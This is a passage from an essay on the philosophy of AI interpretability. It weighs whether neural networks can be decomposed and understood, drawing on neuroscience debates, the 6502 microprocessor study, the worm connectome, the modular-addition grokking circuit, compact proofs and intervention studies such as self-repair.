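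A case from *Emergence in the brain, Part II* falls short of this standard. Activity in monkeys' frontal cortex was strong and lasting when they noticed a faint image, but weaker and short-lived when they missed it. A simple model reproduced this, and no one could assign its dynamics to any single node. But the model consisted of visual areas and prefrontal cortex, connected in both directions. A mechanist can accept that description, since it consists of parts and their connections.

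Burnston (2021), in *Getting over Atomism*, thinks Silberstein and Chemero are wrong to infer that decomposition fails from forms of complexity such as context-sensitivity and dynamic interaction. He calls this step the "holist inference". In his view, such complexity refutes only atomism, the idea that each part's function hardly depends on the surrounding system. A part can have different functions in different contexts, and researchers can decompose the system within each context. Induction heads in GPT-2 small are a modest example, because they continue a repeated pattern in some texts and help to choose a name in others.

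Burnston's position preserves decomposition, but it can make an explanation too long for people to use. If a part has two functions, researchers can describe both. If it has a slightly different function for each of a million inputs, they can still decompose the network for every input, but their explanation will be about as long as a record of what the network did.

### Chirimuuta on prediction and understanding

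Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that accuracy and understanding have already come into conflict in research on what brain cells compute. Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, she counts a model as intelligible if scientists can see, in general terms, what follows from it without doing exact calculations.

An early model of the motor cortex is easy to understand. It predicts the direction of an arm movement by adding up the cells' preferred directions, each weighted by how fast the cell fires. If a cell that prefers "down" fires at a rate of 10 and one that prefers "left" fires at a rate of 4, the arm should move mostly down and a little to the left. It is easy to see that if the second cell fires faster, the movement will turn further left. The model rests on two false assumptions, about how firing varies with direction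 and how many cells prefer each direction, but researchers used it for nearly three decades to read intended movements from the brain.

Later programs smoothed the noisy recordings by combining them with a prediction of where the arm was going. Researchers then trained a recurrent network to replace these programs, and monkeys using it could move a cursor to targets faster. The network has no explicit assumption built into it about what the cells represent, and its builders can't say in general terms how the cells' firing relates to the movement it predicts. A similar change happened in vision research. Simple models predicted how cells respond to dots and bars of light but failed on photographs and films. Convolutional networks, which are widely used to recognise images, did much better. One was trained only on cells' responses to television static and still predicted their responses to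 real scenes fairly well.

Chirimuuta identifies four features that made the older models intelligible. They suggested a simple wiring diagram, their assumptions about what cells do were explicit, they were largely linear (output rose in proportion to input), and their builders could write down the function from input to output. The networks predict well because they approximate a very complicated nonlinear function, and she thinks this is also why they lack all four features. Better tools might one day recover that function as an equation, but she expects the equation to have far too many terms for anyone to see what follows from it, so the trade-off between prediction and understanding would remain. She concludes that understanding often comes from models that are strictly speaking false, because they simplify nature enough for people to grasp it.

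Her argument needs some adjustment before it applies to interpretability. The networks in her examples are used to predict the activity of brain cells, whereas an interpretability researcher wants to understand the network itself. An exact copy of a network would predict its behavior most accurately but wouldn't help anyone understand it. In interpretability, the trade-off is therefore between explanations of the network, because shorter ones tend to miss more of what it does.

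But Chirimuuta's claim is comparative. A model with a hundred terms is harder to understand than one with two, but it may still be clear enough to someone prepared to work at it. She also limits the claim to systems that simple functions approximate badly, especially when scientists want predictions outside controlled conditions. Researchers have to find out whether a particular behaviour of a language model is also hard to approximate with simple functions.

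In 2020 Chirimuuta opposed neuroscientists who wanted to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control, but she has since moved towards their view. In *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, a review of her 2024 book, Burnston (2024) reports that she now suggests understanding might not require an intelligible model, and that predictive knowledge of observable patterns could be enough. Burnston objects that she assumes deep networks are unintelligible, despite many attempts to find shorter descriptions of them.

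### Understanding a model and understanding what it models

Crook and Kästner, who also defended holistic mechanistic explanation of AI, reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that there is no fundamental trade-off. They concede that complex models are harder to understand than simple ones, which may be true by definition. But they argue that scientists want to understand phenomena, and that how easily one can understand a model is a poor guide to how much one can learn from it.

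Their example has two scientists, Bob and Alice, trying to predict a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob adds up two numbers, and he understands his model perfectly. Alice has a model with five terms, but she makes slips in the arithmetic and always leaves out the fifth. To put figures on it, suppose that the true value is

$$y = 0.8f_1 + 0.9f_2 + 0.7f_3 + 0.2f_4 + 0.1f_5$$

and that every factor is 10, so that $y$ is 27. Bob adds the first two factors and predicts 20. Alice, on a day without slips, predicts 26. Her grasp of her model is only partial, but she knows more than Bob about the behaviour.

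The example shows that someone can have one kind of understanding without the other. It also depends on the factors adding up, so that leaving one out changes the prediction only a little. In the earlier system with $k = 10$, someone who left out the second part would predict 1 when the answer was 12. A partial grasp of a complex model is useful when the missing parts interact weakly with the rest, that is, when the system is nearly decomposable. Crook and Kästner are right that no principle guarantees a trade-off, but for the same reason a given system may still have one. They say that whether a complex model deepens understanding in practice is an empirical question.

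Crook and Kästner also argue that a trained network is hard to understand for two reasons. Training doesn't supply an explanation, and the explanation may not be simple even when someone finds it. Research can overcome the first difficulty, as it did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. For the second, they recommend using many models together, along with diagrams, data and written accounts. In one of their cases, neuroscientists trained two types of recurrent network to hold items in memory. One type had connections that briefly change strength, and the other did not. Both resisted distraction, but the networks with changeable connections coped better with damage and behaved more like a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory without understanding every weight.

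Researchers can't set an artificial network's complexity aside in this way when the network itself is the phenomenon they want to explain. The distinction still helps with the tools they use to study it. They could use an explanatory model that no one fully grasps, or several partial ones, provided they learned something true from each about how the network works.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

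In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the claim about people to the largest AI models. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller one in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, pedestrian detection "would have been a solved problem ages ago".

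Hendrycks and Hiscott think that shortening the description to the main features would lose the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and something dangerous often happens in those situations. They would rather start at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units and strengthen or suppress them. This approach is close to the Hopfieldian view.

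The argument makes it very unlikely that anyone will write a short, accurate summary of everything a large model does. It is much weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, such as the short account of InceptionV1's curve circuit. A short explanation also does not always mean that the system could have been smaller. A telephone directory has to contain every number, but one sentence can explain how to find a number in it. Similarly, a model could use a simple procedure to recall capital cities and still have to store a great many of them.

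Edge cases can be partly explained too. CLIP's mistake about the labelled apple was an edge case, and it could be explained by a few units. It is harder to know where a partial explanation stops being true. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units that seemed to perform one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those units did worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. The explanation was partly right, but nobody could have told from the units alone where it would stop being true.

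Representation engineering has the same problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack, but this is evidence of control, which Krakauer and colleagues warned against treating as understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that removing whole layers often changes a model's behavior only slightly, and infer that single components reveal little. But behavior would also change little if the rest of the network compensated for the missing layers.

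The reliability of a partial explanation depends on how strongly the part it explains interacts with the rest of the network. If the interactions are weak, an account of the curve detectors stays true whatever the rest of the network is doing, and researchers can add accounts of other parts one at a time. If they are strong, parts missing from the explanation could affect the result when the network receives an unfamiliar input. Researchers can measure the strength of these interactions in an artificial network by changing the other activations and checking whether the part still behaves as described.

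## Does a complete description of the parts give understanding?

Researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial network. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a comparably complete description of a nervous system, which he called the "neurophysiologist's nirvana". The essay *Do you understand?* quotes his description: a complete wiring diagram of a species' nervous system, with every synapse marked as excitatory or inhibitory, and perhaps a graph of the impulses in every nerve fibre during each kind of behaviour. Dawkins did not think this would amount to understanding, which he expected to come from "distillation of general principles at a higher level". His model was genetics, where biologists inferred the main principles of inheritance from outward evidence long before they thought seriously about what a gene looks like inside.

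A network's weights and a log of its activations give interpretability researchers roughly what Dawkins described. His claim is easier to assess with systems whose parts researchers have already described almost completely, such as a computer chip, a roundworm and a small transformer.

### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. This wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulator based on it to run real games, and the simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated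 each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behaviour of the chip.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, one of the games, but a neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might conclude that some cells were. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add two digits, and some games need a particular circuit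 before the first frame while others don't.

The other analyses gave results that looked much like published findings about brains.

| Analysis | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
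| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | Very simple interactions are enough to produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity within a region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | The accumulator also affects the registers, but the analysis of Pitfall missed this |
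| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

An engineer would instead say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and that the decoded signals switch on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from registers, small stores inside the chip, and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders for single binary digits. Given 1 and 1, an adder produces 0 and carries 1, because two is written 10 in binary. Each adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Most of this description doesn't mention individual transistors, but an engineer can trace it down to one when necessary.

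Some neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that part of the audience at one workshop accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski pointed out that brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, that they vary from moment to moment, and that they have no separate software. The last difference matters for the damage experiment because Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the code on their cartridges, so nobody should expect to find the difference in the chip. A language model falls somewhere between a brain and a chip. Training changes its weights, as learning changes a brain, but a user can make the same weights do very different things by changing the prompt.

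### A wiring list is not yet a mechanism

Mechanists instead reply that the chip study never tested mechanistic explanation. Jonas and Kording gave their methods a list of parts and connections, without the activities and organisation that a mechanism also needs. The engineer's description includes both. It also has nested levels, since the adder is a working part of the arithmetic unit and the gates are working parts of the adder. On this view, the chip is a good example of how a mechanistic explanation succeeds, and the experiments show only that some popular methods don't find one.

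Jonas and Kording's own conclusions support much of this reply. They write that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with "the approaches they are currently taking". They suggest that damaging the chip would have revealed more if they could have made it repeat one mathematical operation, because starting up a game uses many operations at once. They add that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Both suggestions fit Krakauer and colleagues' advice to study the task before the circuit.

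A mechanist who gives this reply has to agree with Dawkins that a complete list of parts isn't enough, because the reply separates mechanistic explanation from the list. The reply also leaves researchers without a way to get from the list to an explanation. The engineers who understand the 6502 didn't have to find its adders in a list of 3,510 transistors, because the chip's designers had put them there on purpose, whereas nobody designed the corresponding parts of a trained network.

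### A worm whose wiring was not the whole story

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, and they know the worm's full genome and all its cell types. *Do you understand?* quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon, who observed that after about twenty years of knowing the connections, biologists still had no comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system generates its behaviour.

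One possible reason is that the map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording from others throughout the worm's head, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons. The measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Using mutant worms, they traced part of the difference to chemicals that neurons release into their surroundings. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct connection. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

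The worm is weaker evidence for Dawkins's claim than it first seems, because biologists lacked a full description of its parts as well as a full account of its behaviour. An artificial network has no hidden chemistry, and its weights already specify the sign and strength of every connection. But the worm still shows that a description can be complete in its own terms, with every synapse mapped, and omit facts that matter to the behaviour. The new atlas supplies many of those facts, but its 23,433 measurements don't explain how the worm decides to turn around.

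### A network that adds on a circle

A small transformer is a better test, because researchers had a complete description of its parts and then found a much shorter one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113). It soon got those right but failed on the rest. It started to answer unseen questions correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

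The network has more than 220,000 weights, and reading them reveals nothing that looks like addition. Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number $k$, let

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and put the number $a$ at the angle $wa$. The network first converts each input into the coordinates of its point on the circle, which are $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for the first number and $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$ for the second. Adding the numbers now means adding the angles. The next layers do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

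$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then has to give a score to every possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. It does so by measuring how far $c$ is from the sum on the circle:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For each $c$, the numbers $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed, so the output weights can store them. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so $w(a+b-c)$ is either zero or $k$ turns, and the score is always 1.

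With $k = 14$, each step of one moves 14/113 of a turn around the circle, or about 44.6 degrees. If $a = 100$ and $b = 20$, then $a$ lies at 140.2 degrees and $b$ at 172.0 after whole turns are removed, so their sum lies at 312.2. The right answer, 7, also lies at 312.2 degrees, so it scores 1. But 15 lies only 3.2 degrees away, at 309.0, and scores 0.998, so the network could hardly distinguish the two using this value of $k$ alone.

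It gets around the problem by using several circles at once. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call key frequencies. On the circle with $k = 35$, the numbers 7 and 15 are 172 degrees apart, so 15 scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, the totals are:

- for $c = 7$: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5
- for $c = 15$: 0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418 ≈ 1.4

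The cosines reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing the key frequencies from the scores made the network do worse than guessing, and removing everything else cut its average error by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

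The drop in error is impressive, but it also shows that the explanation is incomplete. A formula that does a task better than the network leaves out whatever makes the network slightly worse. It explains why the network gets its answers right, but not why its confidence in them is slightly lower than it could be.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to learn something they could not have seen from the network's answers. By tracking the key frequencies during training, they found that the circular method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network was still failing on unseen questions. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. Someone with only a complete record of the weights at every step would have had all this information but would not have known which quantities to track. *A Mechanistic Study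 of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that answers with pictures of numbers, so the account has also helped researchers study a very different system.

### The part that stayed a black box

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the network's method as a "completely understandable algorithm". The algorithm is understandable, but researchers did not yet fully understand how the network carries it out. The trigonometric identities require it to multiply one wave by another. Some of the attention heads can do this approximately, because they multiply the information from each input by an attention weight. The MLP's units, however, can only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the required cosines and sines were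 present in the MLP's activations, and that 433 of its 512 units closely followed simple formulas with a single frequency. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the units produce these values.

Other researchers had described the MLP of a similar network by listing what it did for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that such a list is no shorter than the thing it describes and gives little insight. It proposes that the MLP performs numerical integration, finding the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many thin rectangles.

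The idea is easiest to see in networks that use a variant of the method, in which the attention layer simply adds the waves for the two inputs. Their sum is a wave whose angle is $x = w(a+b)/2$, half of what the network needs, so the MLP has to double the angle. Suppose each unit receives $\cos(x - \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is an offset that differs from unit to unit. The unit replaces negative values with zero, and its outgoing weight is proportional to $\cos 2\varphi$. If there are many units with evenly spaced offsets, their combined output is close to

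$$\int_0^{2\pi} \max(0, \cos(x-\varphi))\,\cos 2\varphi \; d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos 2x$$

The result is proportional to $\cos(w(a+b))$, as required. Each unit supplies one rectangle, and with more units the total comes closer to the true area. One explanation now covers hundreds of units that had needed separate formulas, and the units differ only in their offsets.

### Complete in which sense?

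People who disagree about whether a complete description gives understanding often mean different things by "complete". In the strictest sense, a complete description includes every detail, as the transistor list and the weight file do. Craver's ideal description includes everything *relevant* to the phenomenon. A more modest aim is to include enough to answer a stated question.

The addition network's weights include every detail, but they were available before anyone understood the network. The account with five circles is enough to explain why the network favours 7 over 15, but it doesn't cover how the MLP works, and the MLP clearly matters to the result. Explaining why the network needs hundreds of units, or what would happen if half of them were removed, requires the later work on integration.

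Dawkins's claim is therefore right about the first kind of completeness, and the chip and the addition network both support it. The claim is less clearly right about the second kind, because a description of only what is relevant, and how it is organised, might contain the sort of higher-level principle he wanted. To write such a description, mechanists need a way to decide what is relevant.

### Why quarter-neurons are a problem

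Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principled way of deciding how much detail an explanation should include. Her example is a neuron that releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation refers to membranes, channels and ions. She constructs some bad alternatives. One divides the neuron into four large chunks and says that a change in the first alters the second, and so on to the end. Another describes every atom. Both describe real causes and organised parts that lead from the input to the output. Hardly anyone would accept either as a good explanation, but she finds that the standards mechanists have proposed don't exclude them.

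Craver's test of mutual manipulability does not rule out dividing a neuron into quarters and counting each quarter as a part. Interfering with a quarter changes what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what happens in each quarter. Requiring parts to have stable properties doesn't help much either. The quarters keep the properties that matter for as long as the neuron keeps working, and the most stable parts would be the atoms. Mechanists could say that the right parts are the ones scientists accept, but Franklin-Hall replies that this reports what scientists do without explaining why they are right to do it.

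She finds the same difficulty with levels. Mechanists usually recommend explaining a system by the parts one level down, but to identify those parts they must first say what counts as a real part. They also need to explain why one should stop at that level and not continue down to the atoms.

It is easy to divide a network into arbitrary parts, like quarter-neurons. Someone could split the 512 MLP units of the addition network into four blocks of 128 by their position in the file. Damaging a block would probably change the output, and changing the inputs would change the block's activity. Nanda and colleagues grouped the units by frequency instead. The 44 units in the group for $k = 14$ affect the output almost entirely through the cosine and sine for that frequency, so one line can describe their contribution. An arbitrary block would presumably contain units from several groups, and its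 description would have to list them all. Mechanists could answer part of Franklin-Hall's charge by preferring the division that allows the shortest account for a given accuracy, but they would still have to decide how much accuracy to require.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

De Regt's test of intelligibility, which Chirimuuta applied to models of the brain, suggests a different standard. He considers a theory intelligible if people can see what follows from it without exact calculation. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with an intelligible theory and the explanation fits the evidence. His standard example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Anyone who grasps it can see that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

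The weights of the addition network fail this test, since nobody can see what follows from 220,000 numbers without running the network. The account with the circles passes, because someone who understands it can see, for instance, that losing the frequency $k = 35$ would make 15 a closer competitor to 7, since the two lie almost opposite each other on that frequency's circle. A calculation with the frequencies weighted equally confirms this, as the lead of 7 over 15 falls from 3.6 to 1.6.

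De Regt's standard depends on the people involved, since a physicist may find a theory intelligible that a biologist does not. Franklin-Hall describes an opponent who would use this against the standard, holding that the best explanation of anything is in terms of fundamental physics and that scientists give simpler ones only because "human minds are too weak" to grasp it. De Regt's standard would not refute this opponent's view of which explanation is best regardless of audience. But interpretability researchers want to know whether they themselves understand a network, and a standard for that has to take account of what people can do.

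An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong, as was Gamow's proposal that amino acids fit into holes in DNA. Researchers therefore need a way to check that a short account of a network hasn't left out anything important.

### Measuring understanding by proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using mathematical proofs to test whether a description of a network gives understanding. Each proof guarantees that the network's accuracy is at least some value. Running the network on every possible input gives a perfect guarantee, but it takes a very long calculation and requires no idea of how the network works. Someone who understands the network should reach a good guarantee with much less work. Gross and colleagues therefore measure both the proof's length and its tightness, meaning how close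 the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, with attention but no MLPs, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 12, 50, 49 and 3, a network therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, and 50 gets the highest score.

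The proofs use this account to avoid checking all 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. One proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If neither of two smaller numbers can cause an error when it appears with the largest one, a mixture of the two can't either, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the account, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers together.

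| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Cubic | The division of the network into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Best sub-cubic proof in this comparison | The full account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

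The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Across the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of similar length that assume attention depends only on the size of each number, the guarantees were tighter for networks in which this assumption was closer to being true. Shortness and tightness together thus measure something like understanding, because a false account gives a loose guarantee and an account that explains nothing gives a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends the method for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

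Proofs are a much harsher test than replacing the unexplained parts with average values, as Wang and colleagues did, because a proof must assume that those parts do as much damage as they could. This is a problem when small errors pass through several steps. Gross and colleagues could approximate one combined step of the attention calculation with little error. When they approximated each of its ingredients separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in practice.

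A loose guarantee may therefore mean that researchers have misunderstood a network, or only that they can't prove its small irregularities are harmless. The networks in the study got almost every answer right, so the fall from 99.9% to 70.2% reflects only how much accuracy the proof can guarantee. Someone who knows that the networks attend to larger numbers and copy them seems to understand the networks better than 70.2% suggests.

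Two million operations is short for a computer, but a person could not read a proof of that length, and de Regt's standard requires people to see consequences without calculating at all. Proofs can show that one way of dividing a network gives a better guarantee than another for the same amount of work, which is a principled reason to reject arbitrary blocks of units. But they don't settle how much detail to include. In the table, every gain in brevity reduces accuracy, and the method doesn't determine which row is the best explanation. That depends on whether someone wants a rough idea of how the network works or a guarantee strong enough to rely on. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about networks they had already interpreted by other means.

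### Trying the tools on networks

All these methods assess an explanation after someone has found it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, asks which tools are good at finding explanations. She accepts Jonas and Kording's worry that neuroscientists rarely check whether their methods lead to understanding, but thinks trained networks are a better test case than a microprocessor because they resemble brains more closely and learn their tasks.

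Jonas and Kording chose the 6502 because engineers know how it works, but Lindsay sees an advantage in studying systems that researchers don't yet understand. Researchers who know the answer may unconsciously steer their analysis towards it and end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. Lindsay quotes Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". She proposes that researchers use a tool to form a hypothesis about how a network works, then test it with a new experiment on the same network. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced only a plausible story.

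A neuroscientist whose explanation doesn't fit the data can blame signals from a region that nobody recorded, and the worm's wiring shows that this can be a good reason. An artificial network has no unrecorded regions, so a failure to explain it has to come from the analysis.

Some of neuroscience's methods have done badly when applied to artificial networks. Studies found that selectivity matters much less to a network's performance than expected, and that strong selectivity can even go with worse performance. This casts doubt on neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a cell which responds strongly and selectively to something is important for processing it. Another popular method compares systems by how similarly they represent a set of inputs. In recurrent networks, its results were influenced by features that had nothing to do with the networks' function. Analyzing how activity changed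 over time gave more consistent results.

Lindsay's method could also help to settle whether complete descriptions give understanding. Researchers could train a network on a task for which nobody knows the algorithm, then give one group the network's weights and a full record of its activity, and another group only a short account of its mechanism. Both groups would then predict, without running the network, how it would respond to unfamiliar inputs and to damage that nobody had yet tried. Dawkins's view implies that the first group would do poorly until it had worked out a short account of its own, so he would be wrong if the group did well without one.

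The second group's results would support Craver's ideal of completeness if its predictions were accurate and became more accurate as the researchers added relevant details, such as the workings of an MLP. But if accurate predictions required an account almost as long as the weights, a description of every relevant detail would be no more useful to a person than a description of every detail. A result from one network would settle the question only for that network, and the addition network is about as favourable a case as anyone could choose because it has a single, well-defined task.

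## Do interventions identify a single mechanism?

Much of the evidence that a small transformer adds numbers on circles came from interventions, which researchers also use to test most claims about circuits. An intervention can show that a part matters to a behaviour, but researchers also want to know what the part does and whether a different account would fit the same results.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it changes the network's behaviour) from its causal role (the particular operation it performs). They argue that removing or patching a component can show that it is relevant but leave several accounts of its role open.

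### A brain region that birds can sing without

One of their examples comes from zebra finches, which learn a courtship song. The song is controlled by a brain region called HVC, which receives signals from another region, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that briefly silencing Nif severely degraded the song at once. After permanent damage to Nif, however, the song recovered within days. This recovery casts doubt on the obvious conclusion from the brief silencing, that Nif helps to produce the learned pattern.

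The song was disrupted because losing the usual input from Nif disturbed activity in HVC. That activity and the song returned to normal over the same few days. The birds could then sing without Nif, so the pattern of the song can't depend on information that only Nif supplies. The effect of the brief silencing came mainly from HVC's sudden loss of its usual input. Otchy and colleagues reported a similar contrast in rats, where briefly silencing the motor cortex disrupted a learned movement that recovers after permanent damage to the same area.

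Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a similar case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model had to choose between two cities when asked for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut its preference for the right city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. The selected units also mattered on ten new questions. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the units help the model recall capitals.

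Yavuz then replaced the units' activations with the values they had on other capital questions, and the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could carry little information about Paris in particular. Setting them to zero had removed an almost constant signal that later parts of the model depended on. The study is small, but it shows that comparing the chosen units with random ones isn't enough to establish that the chosen units hold information relevant to the question.

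### Language models that compensate for damage

Interventions can also make an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model recalls facts. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's answer, then removed the layer and measured how far the score fell. The fall was often much smaller than the direct contribution, because later layers compensated for the removal.

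This compensation, called self-repair, typically restored about 70% of what the removal took away. For example, if a layer directly adds 2 points to the score, removing it should lower the score by 2 points if nothing else changes. With 70% compensation, the score falls by only 0.6. Some of the repair came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

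Engineers sometimes train networks with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on it. Hu and colleagues cite later work showing that the amount of self-repair varies from one input to the next. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to the effect they measure.

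Both cases bear on mutual manipulability, the proposal that a part of a system is a component if changing either the part or the system changes the other. Nif plausibly passes this test and may well be a component of normal singing. But passing doesn't show what Nif contributes, or that birds can sing without it. A layer that makes a large direct contribution could come close to failing the test, because removing it barely changes the answer. Failing wouldn't prove that the layer isn't a component, but researchers who build a circuit by discarding whatever they can remove harmlessly would leave it out.

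Craver later proposed that a mechanism's components lie causally between its input and its output. This criterion works better for networks that self-repair, because researchers can trace the layer's contribution in the intact network. But a component's position on a path from input to output doesn't determine its role either.

### Different settings, the same rhythm

Self-repair is one sign that a network can produce a behaviour in more than one way. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts or arrangements, rather than spare copies of one part, can do the same job.

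A well-known example is a small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters that makes stomach muscles contract in a regular order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, each with three model cells. The versions differed in synapse strength and in how much current their ion channels could carry. About 450,000 produced a rhythm with timings in the range measured in real animals. Two versions could have almost identical rhythms even though their synapses and channels differed greatly.

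So no single set of values explains the rhythm in every animal. But each animal has only one set of values at a time, and someone could in principle measure them and work out how they produce its rhythm.

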